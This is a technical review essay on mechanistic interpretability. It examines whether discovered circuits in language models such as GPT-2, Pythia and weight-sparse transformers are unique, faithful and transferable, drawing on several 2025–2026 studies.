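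These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in the 160M and 410M models. By then the model has already computed the answer, so the swap could succeed regardless of how the model computed it. The result shows that the model stores its answer in the same format for rare and common words, but gives little evidence about the earlier steps.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer did the opposite.

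In these six models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks.

But these two rules require different answers to otherwise identical prompts, so a circuit for one rule can't succeed at the other. Transfer tests can't separate two mechanisms that give the same answers. In the network with two copies, {A} and {B} each work on every input, so both pass any transfer test despite sharing no nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence whether Pythia has several independent pathways.

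The contents of the strict core are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Language models copy repeated sequences with previous-token heads and induction heads, two of the groups in GPT-2's indirect object circuit. In this task, the induction heads find the word that followed the current word's earlier occurrence. The strict core includes every head classed as an induction head in Pythia-1B, and seven of eight in Pythia-410M. The circuits thus seem to share the main copying steps but differ in many supporting edges.

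ACDC either keeps an edge at every position in the text or removes it at every position, so the transfer tests would miss it if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. Scores for individual positions showed a small difference between bands, but nobody has tested whether this difference affects the answers.

### A core in Pythia, almost none in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, all 20 penalised circuits for GPT-2 have 11 edges in common, which make up 1.2% of an average circuit. For Pythia-1.4B, all 15 circuits have 350 edges in common, or 15% of the average circuit's 2,277.

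The shared set gets smaller as more circuits have to agree on it. If each search picks one of two copies at random, the chance that all five searches pick the same copy is 1 in 16, and the chance that all 20 do is about 1 in 524,000. The same network could therefore have almost no strict core across 20 circuits and still have a majority core that works perfectly. Using a majority core of the 20 GPT-2 circuits would make the comparison fairer.

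The search method probably matters more than the model. In GPT-2, even the mask-learning runs without the penalty shared only about 2% of an average circuit, while the ACDC runs with counterfactual values shared about half.

A small intersection can still account for much of a model's performance. With only the 11 shared edges, GPT-2 picks the right name over 90% of the time, while the strict core in Pythia-1.4B gets about 12% of answers right. But the copying task is harder, because it requires the exact word out of the whole vocabulary, whereas guessing between two names is right half the time.

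Méloux and colleagues, who study circuit discovery as statistical estimation, suggest that a circuit may have a stable core and a changing periphery. The Pythia circuits fit this description, and many of the edges that vary between searches are also marginal by an independent measure. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by a separate gradient method, 59–84% of the edges unique to one condition fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, compared with 20–32% of the edges in the strict core.

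### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale varied the analysis instead of the words. He took GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task, and combined seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective used to score edges
- the type of ablation
- the counterfactual prompts
- the measure used to judge a circuit
- the threshold a circuit must reach
- the form of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts

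Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time. The other six gave 15,840 combinations, but no circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561 usable results with 3,218 distinct circuits.

The median overlap between two results was 4%, mostly because the circuits vary so much in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely within a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Based on the number of circuits at each size, 47% of all pairs couldn't overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Mahale describes the circuits as almost disjoint, but the median is weak evidence that they use different parts of the model. Overlap between circuits of the same size would be more informative.

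A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a statement about how the model works. In the main version, this gives the part of the model where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c analyses out of N produce statement c, the chance that two analyses disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This "flip rate" was 73.2%. The most common result was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale calls these two results contradictory.

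As complete accounts of the model, they are. But they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges produce the same statement, and "early layers, distributed" is the only statement about distributed circuits common enough to include them. Some heads in this task also detect the repeated name before later heads copy the other name, so a small circuit might cover only the last stage while a large one includes everything that feeds it.

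Differences in size don't explain all the disagreement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. This average understates the disagreement among sparse circuits, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never disagreed with others of the same size. Going by the published figures, the full statement differs in about 45% of same-size pairs below 5,000 edges.

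The discovered circuits are not arbitrary, since at equal size the full statement flipped less often for them (27.5%) than for random circuits (42.3%). Pooling all sizes reversed this result, to 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP block and so always yields the same statement.

### Does a kappa of 0.015 show different functions?

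Mahale anticipated the objection that these might be interchangeable circuits like those in Pythia. To test it, he checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracy alone:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals p_e. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

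This conclusion holds for the pool as a whole, but many of the circuits don't do the task. A third of them have only 10 edges, the smallest size, and circuits that small are about 51% accurate, barely better than guessing. Two circuits that can't do the task can't be rival explanations of how the model does it.

The selection rule helps explain why the results include such circuits. Of the 7,561 results, 3,947 were chosen by comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit damages the behaviour, and only 877 by sufficiency. A circuit can be necessary without being sufficient, so many of the results were never candidates for a sufficient explanation.

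Kappa is hard to interpret for accurate circuits because they make few errors. Suppose two circuits are each wrong on 5 of 100 prompts. If their errors are unrelated, we expect them to agree on 90.5 prompts on average. If they share no errors, they agree on 90 and kappa is −0.05, but if they share just one, they agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16. Two circuits could perform the same computation but fail on different borderline prompts because they omit different minor edges.

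Kappa is more informative at medium accuracy, and Mahale's evidence seems stronger there because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. We would expect circuits that share a mechanism to fail on some of the same prompts.

But the comparison may not always have used the same prompts. The seed determines which prompts an analysis samples, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched prompts between analyses with different seeds. With five seeds and two forms of prompt, only about one pair of analyses in ten shares both. If the paper matched prompts by their position in each sample, most pairs would compare unrelated prompts, and kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

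The same problem may affect the Pythia results, where kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. It would be strange if circuits found on the same kind of words behaved less alike. But two circuits from the same band always come from different draws, and each draw has its own test prompts. If Bayat Makou and colleagues scored each circuit on its own draw's prompts, that would explain the near-zero kappa.

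They instead emphasise that their circuits agree on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models. This agreement is also weak evidence, because circuits with the average accuracies of these models would agree on about 79–93% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Comparing how strongly each circuit favours the right answer on the same prompts would be more informative than comparing only whether each circuit answers correctly.

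Some of the variation in GPT-2 is probably noise in the search. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge on individual prompts, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With gradient approximations like those in Mahale's grid, it often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues also found nearly disjoint circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after changing the analysis settings. For the indirect object task, though, those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. They point out that unstable results are consistent with there being several valid explanations but don't prove it, because finite samples and approximation errors can also cause instability.

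The two studies are compatible. In Pythia, ACDC found working circuits that differ in structure but transfer between words, so low overlap doesn't imply a different function. In GPT-2, different settings led to different circuits and different descriptions, which is good evidence that the description depends on the analysis. But many of those circuits don't work, so they are weak evidence that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for the task.

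Overlap can still be useful for comparing tasks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested how well circuits for one task worked on another. The overlap between two tasks' circuits explained 70–74% of the variation in this transfer. In Pythia, overlap and transfer were nearly uncorrelated within each model. The difference makes sense because unrelated tasks produce both high and low transfer, while nearly all the copying circuits transfer well, leaving little variation to predict.

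High overlap doesn't prove a shared function either, because the same components can apparently serve different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports identical circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification in Gemma-2 models when the circuits consist of whole components.

### Filing a circuit with a regulator

Mahale's practical concern is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". None of the provisions he quotes mentions circuits, but a provider might offer a circuit as evidence. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027.

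Mahale proposes that a provider list every defensible way to do the analysis, run them all, and report how many support the filed statement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% would have to support it. For GPT-2, 41.1% did, and even with only two possible statements the figure was 72.9%. Standardizing any single choice would not solve this. Using the same measure to judge circuits would lower the flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%, and standardizing any other choice would leave it at 70% or more.

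This is a useful test of whether a second analyst would reach the same conclusion, but it doesn't check whether the conclusion is true. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges would pass perfectly, because they all produce the same statement. A regulator would also need to require that the circuits perform the task on new prompts, and that their statement differs from that of random circuits of the same size.

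Excluding circuits that perform near chance might remove much of the disagreement, or the remaining circuits might still point to different layers. Mahale has registered a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160M, with 924 searches on the same task. Reporting the flip rate separately for accurate circuits of equal size would show how much disagreement remains.

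## Answer-changing neuron groups: all 4,096 subsets measured

The searches in GPT-2 and Pythia could only sample from the possible circuits. With only 12 candidate neurons, there are 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one in a real language model. Ömer Tekin Yavuz did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) for groups of neurons that change a model's answer. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP block computes internally and then combines into its output.

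The study responds to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in current language models have one main job, so researchers can study them directly. In one example, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When 18 "Lion King" neurons are removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

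The comparison is good evidence that these neurons matter. But four of them might have been enough, or a different 18 might have worked as well. Yavuz notes that Goodfire doesn't explain in its account how it chose the number 18 or how it removed the neurons, and that it gives no results for smaller subsets.

### Enough to produce an answer, or enough to change one

"Sufficient" has two meanings here. In a retained-edge evaluation, a circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. In the Lion King experiment, a group of neurons is sufficient if it changes the answer while everything else is intact.

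*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced a model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject, with all other neurons set to their averages. In another experiment, the researchers asked 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, rescaling a single neuron and leaving everything else alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". Although that neuron can change the answer, it is probably not enough to produce the correct one by itself.

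Neither kind of sufficiency implies the other. Cutting one wire puts out a lamp, but that wire can't light the lamp alone. Either copy in the two-copy network can produce the output alone, but removing just one changes nothing.

A model also needs far more neurons to produce its answers than an experimenter needs to change a single answer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in use raised prediction loss by 2.9%. The remaining neurons number about 320 per layer, and the selection changes with every token. With the same limit on the loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times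 as many neurons in total.

### Choosing the 12 neurons

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" leads first to Simba, the "bridge", and then to Scar. The three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, knew nearly every step separately but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 chains that it answered correctly with a margin of at least 1, where

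m = logit(Scar) − logit(Simba)

Patching a neuron replaces its value at the last token of the prompt with the value it has when the model answers the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The effect of patching a set S is the drop in the margin, Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S), where m₀ is the margin without patching and m(S) is the margin with S patched. The answer flips to the bridge when Δ(S) is greater than m₀.

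For each chain, the procedure was:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect on the margin from gradients, as edge attribution patching does for edges.
2. Patch the 300 neurons with the highest estimates, one at a time, and measure the real effects.
3. Select the six with the strongest measured effects, and the next six by estimated effect.
4. Patch every subset of these 12 and record the margin.

The last six places can go to neurons that are weak alone. But both scores rate neurons one at a time, so the selection could still miss two neurons that only have an effect together.

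With every subset measured, Yavuz could check whether a subset that flips the answer is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller subset within it also flips the answer. An earlier version of the check removed one neuron at a time, which can mislead, as in the small networks.

### How many neurons it takes

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 chains | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
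| The model's text then starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| 12 random neurons flip the answer | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest flipping subset, Lion King | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

No flip needed all 12 neurons, and in 8 of the 28 flipped chains a single neuron was enough. Some flips change the answer less than the one from Scar to Simba. For the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the patched Qwen model outputs "Liverpool, England", which counts as a flip although it still includes the right country.

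These are the smallest subsets of the 12 candidates, and the whole model might contain smaller ones. The sizes up to six are probably close to the smallest possible for this kind of patching. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so the smallest set that flips the answer should consist of the strongest neurons, and the candidates include the six strongest that Yavuz measured. For the two chains that needed seven or eight neurons, including a neuron that narrowly missed selection might have reduced the number.

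The numbers are also small because these models are easy to push towards the bridge, which is already their usual mistake. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths.

In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, so neither is the only subset that can do it, even among 12 neurons. Yavuz identified these pairs by their margins and didn't generate text to check them. For the Lion King question in Qwen, Yavuz did generate text with four subsets of four neurons each. All four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

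In the other 11 chains, a disjoint alternative may exist outside the 12 candidates. Excluding those 12 and repeating the selection would be a simple way to look for one.

### Why a larger margin makes subsets overlap

Suppose all 12 neurons lower the margin, their effects add, and together they lower it by 9. If the margin starts at 3, you might be able to split the group into two halves that each lower it by 4.5, and either half would flip the answer. If it starts at 5, any subset that flips the answer must lower the margin by more than 5. The remaining neurons can then lower it by less than 4, so any two flipping subsets share at least one neuron. In general, two disjoint flipping subsets require a total effect greater than 2m₀, where m₀ is the starting margin.

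A subset's effect was on average smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, so two halves can sometimes each flip the answer even if the total effect is below 2m₀. This helps explain why most flipped chains in Llama and Gemma had disjoint subsets that each flipped the answer, even though the median total effect was only 1.8 to 1.9 times the margin.

Yavuz's results fit this reasoning. Disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 flipped chains with a larger margin. The four chains that the full group couldn't flip all had margins of at least 4.6.

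But Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, and describes the finding as exploratory. The 28 cases also aren't independent, because many questions appear in two or three models. Qwen had both the fewest disjoint subsets and the largest margins on the questions that all three models answered, so some of the pattern could come from other differences between the models. Comparing the chains by the ratio of total effect to margin would test the explanation more directly and wouldn't need a cut-off.

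If the explanation is right, the flipping subsets in a confident model may overlap only because 12 neurons don't have enough combined effect for two disjoint subsets to each flip the answer. The overlap therefore isn't evidence of a single mechanism, and a group of 24 might again split into disjoint flipping subsets. Whether a mechanism looks unique depends partly on the threshold, as it did with the pass marks in the five-edge network.

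### A group that passes the random-neuron control

Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons hardly affect any given answer. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing the group lowered the margin by 27% on these questions and by 24% on ten new ones, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it on the original questions. The selected neurons' combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects.

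Zeroing these neurons removes a constant signal that the model relies on, and there is no sign that it removes anything about Paris. The neurons have nearly the same values on every question. Their typical deviation from their average on the other questions was 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. When Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The edge that carries token positions in the compiled model behaved similarly.

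In this content-matched control, the new values come from a prompt with the same format but different content, so the test can only detect content that differs between the prompts. The 12 neurons might still signal that the question is about a capital. Replacing their values with values from questions on another topic could reveal this.

The two-hop groups did better on this control, though part of their effect is also generic. Patching a group with values from another chain's combined question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model, while patching with the matching first step lowered it by 152% to 189%. About half of the effect seems to come from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require the matching bridge. Matching values do more than disrupt the right answer, since they also raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1.

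Yavuz also patched each group on the other chains, using values from those chains' own first steps, but this lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%. When the original question was rephrased, the subsets ranked almost exactly as before, with correlations of 0.97 or more. The groups are therefore tied to particular questions rather than to two-step reasoning in general.

For Goodfire's 18 neurons, a content-matched control could use values from a riddle about another film.

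### Consistent across examples, or specific to one task

A circuit for a whole task should work on more than one question. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested this for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the model's parts with a gradient method and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and separately with individual neurons.

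They call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples. If S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, they measure this by the average of

|S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost in the first case minus the average accuracy lost in the second.

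| Parts | Median share reused across examples | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but not specific, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. A second scoring method gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. There are exceptions. For example, removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not lower the models' accuracy on that task.

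The overlap between component circuits is partly a consequence of their size. An example's circuit contains about 23 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 heads and MLP blocks. Under the main scoring method, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the Gemma circuits, but the model has only 26 of them. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. The models may well reuse these blocks for every task, but circuits of this size and makeup would overlap heavily even if they didn't.

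The scoring method also affected the circuits more than the task did. Two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Low consistency among neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses a new method for every example. Science questions draw on different facts, so they should involve different neurons. Noise in the scores can also affect which of several similar neurons make the top 10%, as it can with edges in GPT-2. The disjoint subsets in Yavuz's chains show that several neurons can be interchangeable even for a single question.

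A sufficient circuit may therefore not be the mechanism of one task, either because it consists largely of parts that every task needs or because it explains only a few of the task's inputs. A circuit that runs alone has to include any general machinery the task requires, so shared parts aren't a fault in a kept-only result. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise. But it also means that editing or removing the circuit to change one behaviour is likely to damage others.

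Addition came closest to having its own components. Li and Subramani compared components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating those found for addition but not for another task removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Although these components are consistent and fairly specific, they probably cannot add by themselves, because they exclude the general components that addition shares with other tasks.

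## Transformers trained with few weights: whether smaller circuits are less ambiguous

Most of the circuits so far come from models that were not trained to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models of similar ability, and some are small enough to draw in full. The evidence that they also have fewer rival circuits is much weaker.

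### Training with most weights at zero

The researchers train the models on Python code. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then gradually reduce the share they keep over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The graph is much finer than in the GPT-2 studies. A node is one MLP neuron, one channel (a single number) of a head's queries, keys or values, or one residual-stream channel that a component reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

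Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model must write ".add" after a variable's name if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to keep the task loss and the number of nodes low. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15) = 86% for the right answer.

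Discarded nodes took their average value over the training data. Counterfactual values would still supply the variable's name in the set-or-string task, because both prompts in a pair share it. A circuit could therefore pass without the nodes that copy the name.

### From an opening quote to the closing one

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

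1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
3. The head's query at the last token is constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its value to the end.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double quote, and a negative one raises the score of the single quote.

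Suppose the key is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens, the query is 5, and the value is 1 or −1 at the quote and 0 elsewhere. The quote then gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10) = 0.94, and the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. If we delete the query and key, the head attends equally to all 11 tokens and outputs 0.09 or −0.09. This output is much weaker but still has the right sign, so the smaller circuit would pass a test that only checks which quote scores higher.

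The real circuit may need its key, since its value channel may be nonzero at other tokens. The circuit's nine edges have only 511 proper subsets, so testing them all would show whether it is subset-minimal, but Gao and colleagues don't report doing this. They use "minimal" for the smallest circuit their pruning finds. They also note that the pruning leaves some nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand from the three circuits they studied closely.

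### How much smaller, and at what cost

On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the intact model severely harms performance on the task, so the circuits also pass a complement test. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), therefore describes the connections of the string-closing circuit as both sufficient and necessary.

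That is fair for the circuit as a whole, but it doesn't mean each connection is individually necessary. The low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 also show that a circuit can pass both tests without being unique.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

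Their strongest evidence for a mechanism comes from a different circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to measure how deeply the lists are nested. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, both in the intact sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

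The same circuit shows that sparse models can still contain duplicate computations. A head in the next attention layer does essentially the same computation. Gao and colleagues removed that layer by hand and rescaled the remaining signal to compensate.

The paper doesn't report a search for alternative circuits. The 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task were used only to tune the pruning method's settings. The paper doesn't compare the resulting circuits, so it doesn't show whether repeated pruning finds the same nodes.

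### One hundred prunings of the same model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models' size advantage mostly held up. All three had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third.

Drori then pruned one sparse model 100 times with different random seeds. The task was to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the correct pronoun, in this case "him". The two names in the pruning prompts always had different genders, so the rules "match the first name's gender" and "choose the opposite of the second name's gender" both work.

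Of the 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. Drori tested these circuits on prompts in which both names have the same gender, where only the first rule is right. Many circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0, while others gave it a much higher probability. The intact model was right 81% of the time, so it can't be relying on the second rule alone.

Sparse training therefore didn't make the circuit unique. Part of the ambiguity comes from the prompts, and adding same-gender prompts would exclude the circuits that follow the wrong rule. We don't know whether the remaining circuits would match, because Drori doesn't report how many nodes the 77 circuits share. We also can't tell whether sparse training reduces the ambiguity, because there is no equivalent set of 100 prunings for a dense model.

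Sheng and Fu report that the groups of connections found in repeated extractions from one model overlapped by 0.78–0.80. This is only slightly more than the 0.75–0.77 overlap between random selections of the same size in their 75%-sparse model.

Drori also found signs that pruning builds circuits that the model doesn't use. With about 30 nodes, a pruned model could follow a woman's name with "when" and a man's with "is" more than 95% of the time, although this pattern makes no sense in English. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. In one pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. It still worked because its value channels were nearly zero at every token except the name, as in the example with quotes. Some nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning.

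Drori blames the pruning method for these problems, not sparse training. Part of the cause is normalisation, which amplifies whatever signal remains after pruning, as it does in self-repair. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale led to larger circuits, which generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so the fix is only partial. Drori also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but suspects that mean ablation might have been more faithful.

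A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to ablate. If the adversary always finds the worst choice, the test is monotonic, so removing nodes one at a time would be enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit. The test still wouldn't determine which of two duplicates to report.

### Sufficient circuits with a backup

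A model can also be sparse in its activity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with dense weights on children's stories as a testbed for interpretability methods. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active produce an output at each token.

The neurons are fairly easy to interpret. Short descriptions written by a language model predicted with 87% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

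Each circuit in this study explains a single prediction, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues added neurons to the circuit step by step and computed two ratios:

F = P(circuit only) / P(full model)

C = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

P is the probability of the predicted word, and F measures faithfulness. C is the result of a complement test, so a low C means the model needs the circuit.

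With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had an F of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a C of 0.2 or less, meaning that removing the circuit cut the probability at least fivefold. Ten circuits passed both tests. Four others passed only the test for F, so they were sufficient but only partly necessary. The table shows these four and, for contrast, one circuit that is clearly necessary.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | C at that size | Neurons needed for C ≤ 0.2 |
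|---|---|---|---|
| "chase" | 13 | 0.467 | 39 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 0.606 | 37 |
| "read" | 10 | 0.596 | More than 50 |
| "mirror" | 3 | 0.905 | More than 50 |
| "cry" | 15 | 0.009 | 3 |

For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%. The probability is still 96% with only three neurons on, and 90% with only those three off. The prediction is therefore overdetermined, since either the three neurons or the rest of the model can make it. By contrast, removing three neurons destroys the prediction of "cry", but reproducing it takes 15 neurons.

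Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high values of C to redundant pathways that support the same word. Some of these pathways may not run through neurons. Attention heads are not candidates for the circuit and stay on in both tests, so they could provide much of the support for the word. A score for the empty circuit would measure their contribution, but the published scores start at one neuron. Removing neurons also changes the input to later layers, and therefore which eight neurons fire there. The redundant pathways may therefore have been active before the removal, or they may become active only after it.

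### Does sparsity leave less room for alternatives?

There are good reasons to expect smaller circuits in these transformers to be less ambiguous. In a dense model, every neuron has at least a weak connection to every channel, and a mask can combine many weak effects into a working circuit. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao counts the absence of such "interference weights" as the big advantage of weight sparsity. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them, which leaves only 32 others to check for another route through these components.

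A finer graph allows more candidate circuits even when each node has few connections. Drori's sparse models have between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, each a possible edge, while the usual graph of GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

Individual weights seem easier to explain in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single MLP weights and had a language model describe when each one matters. They tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori and 1.5% in that model's dense counterpart.

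This method doesn't depend on a task or on pruning, so it avoids the problems Drori found. But it removes one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that duplicate each other, and it leaves about 85% of the nonzero weights unexplained even in the best model. It shows that more weights have a clear role in sparse models, but not that a behaviour has only one sufficient circuit.

### Does a sparse model explain a dense one?

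Even if a sparse model had a unique circuit for a task, that circuit would describe only that model, and a dense model might do the task differently. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from a dense model and a 75%-sparse one on prompts that both models solved. Groups of connections in these circuits overlapped by 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

Starting from an existing model doesn't guarantee that the sparse model will keep the same circuits either. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with a penalty on the number of links between tokens that the attention heads use. The models kept 0.22% and 0.44% of these links with almost no loss of performance. Explaining 90% of the logit difference on standard tasks then took 5 to 97 times fewer links than in the original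 models. But the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 overlapped by only 40–50% with those in the original. Draye and colleagues conclude that the training reorganises the computation and don't claim to preserve the original circuit.

Cutting weights from a trained model may not simplify its circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruned vision transformers had slightly larger circuits than the original model when the circuits reproduced their respective models equally well. Part of the difference may come from the ablation method, since pruned models degrade more when activations are replaced with their average values.

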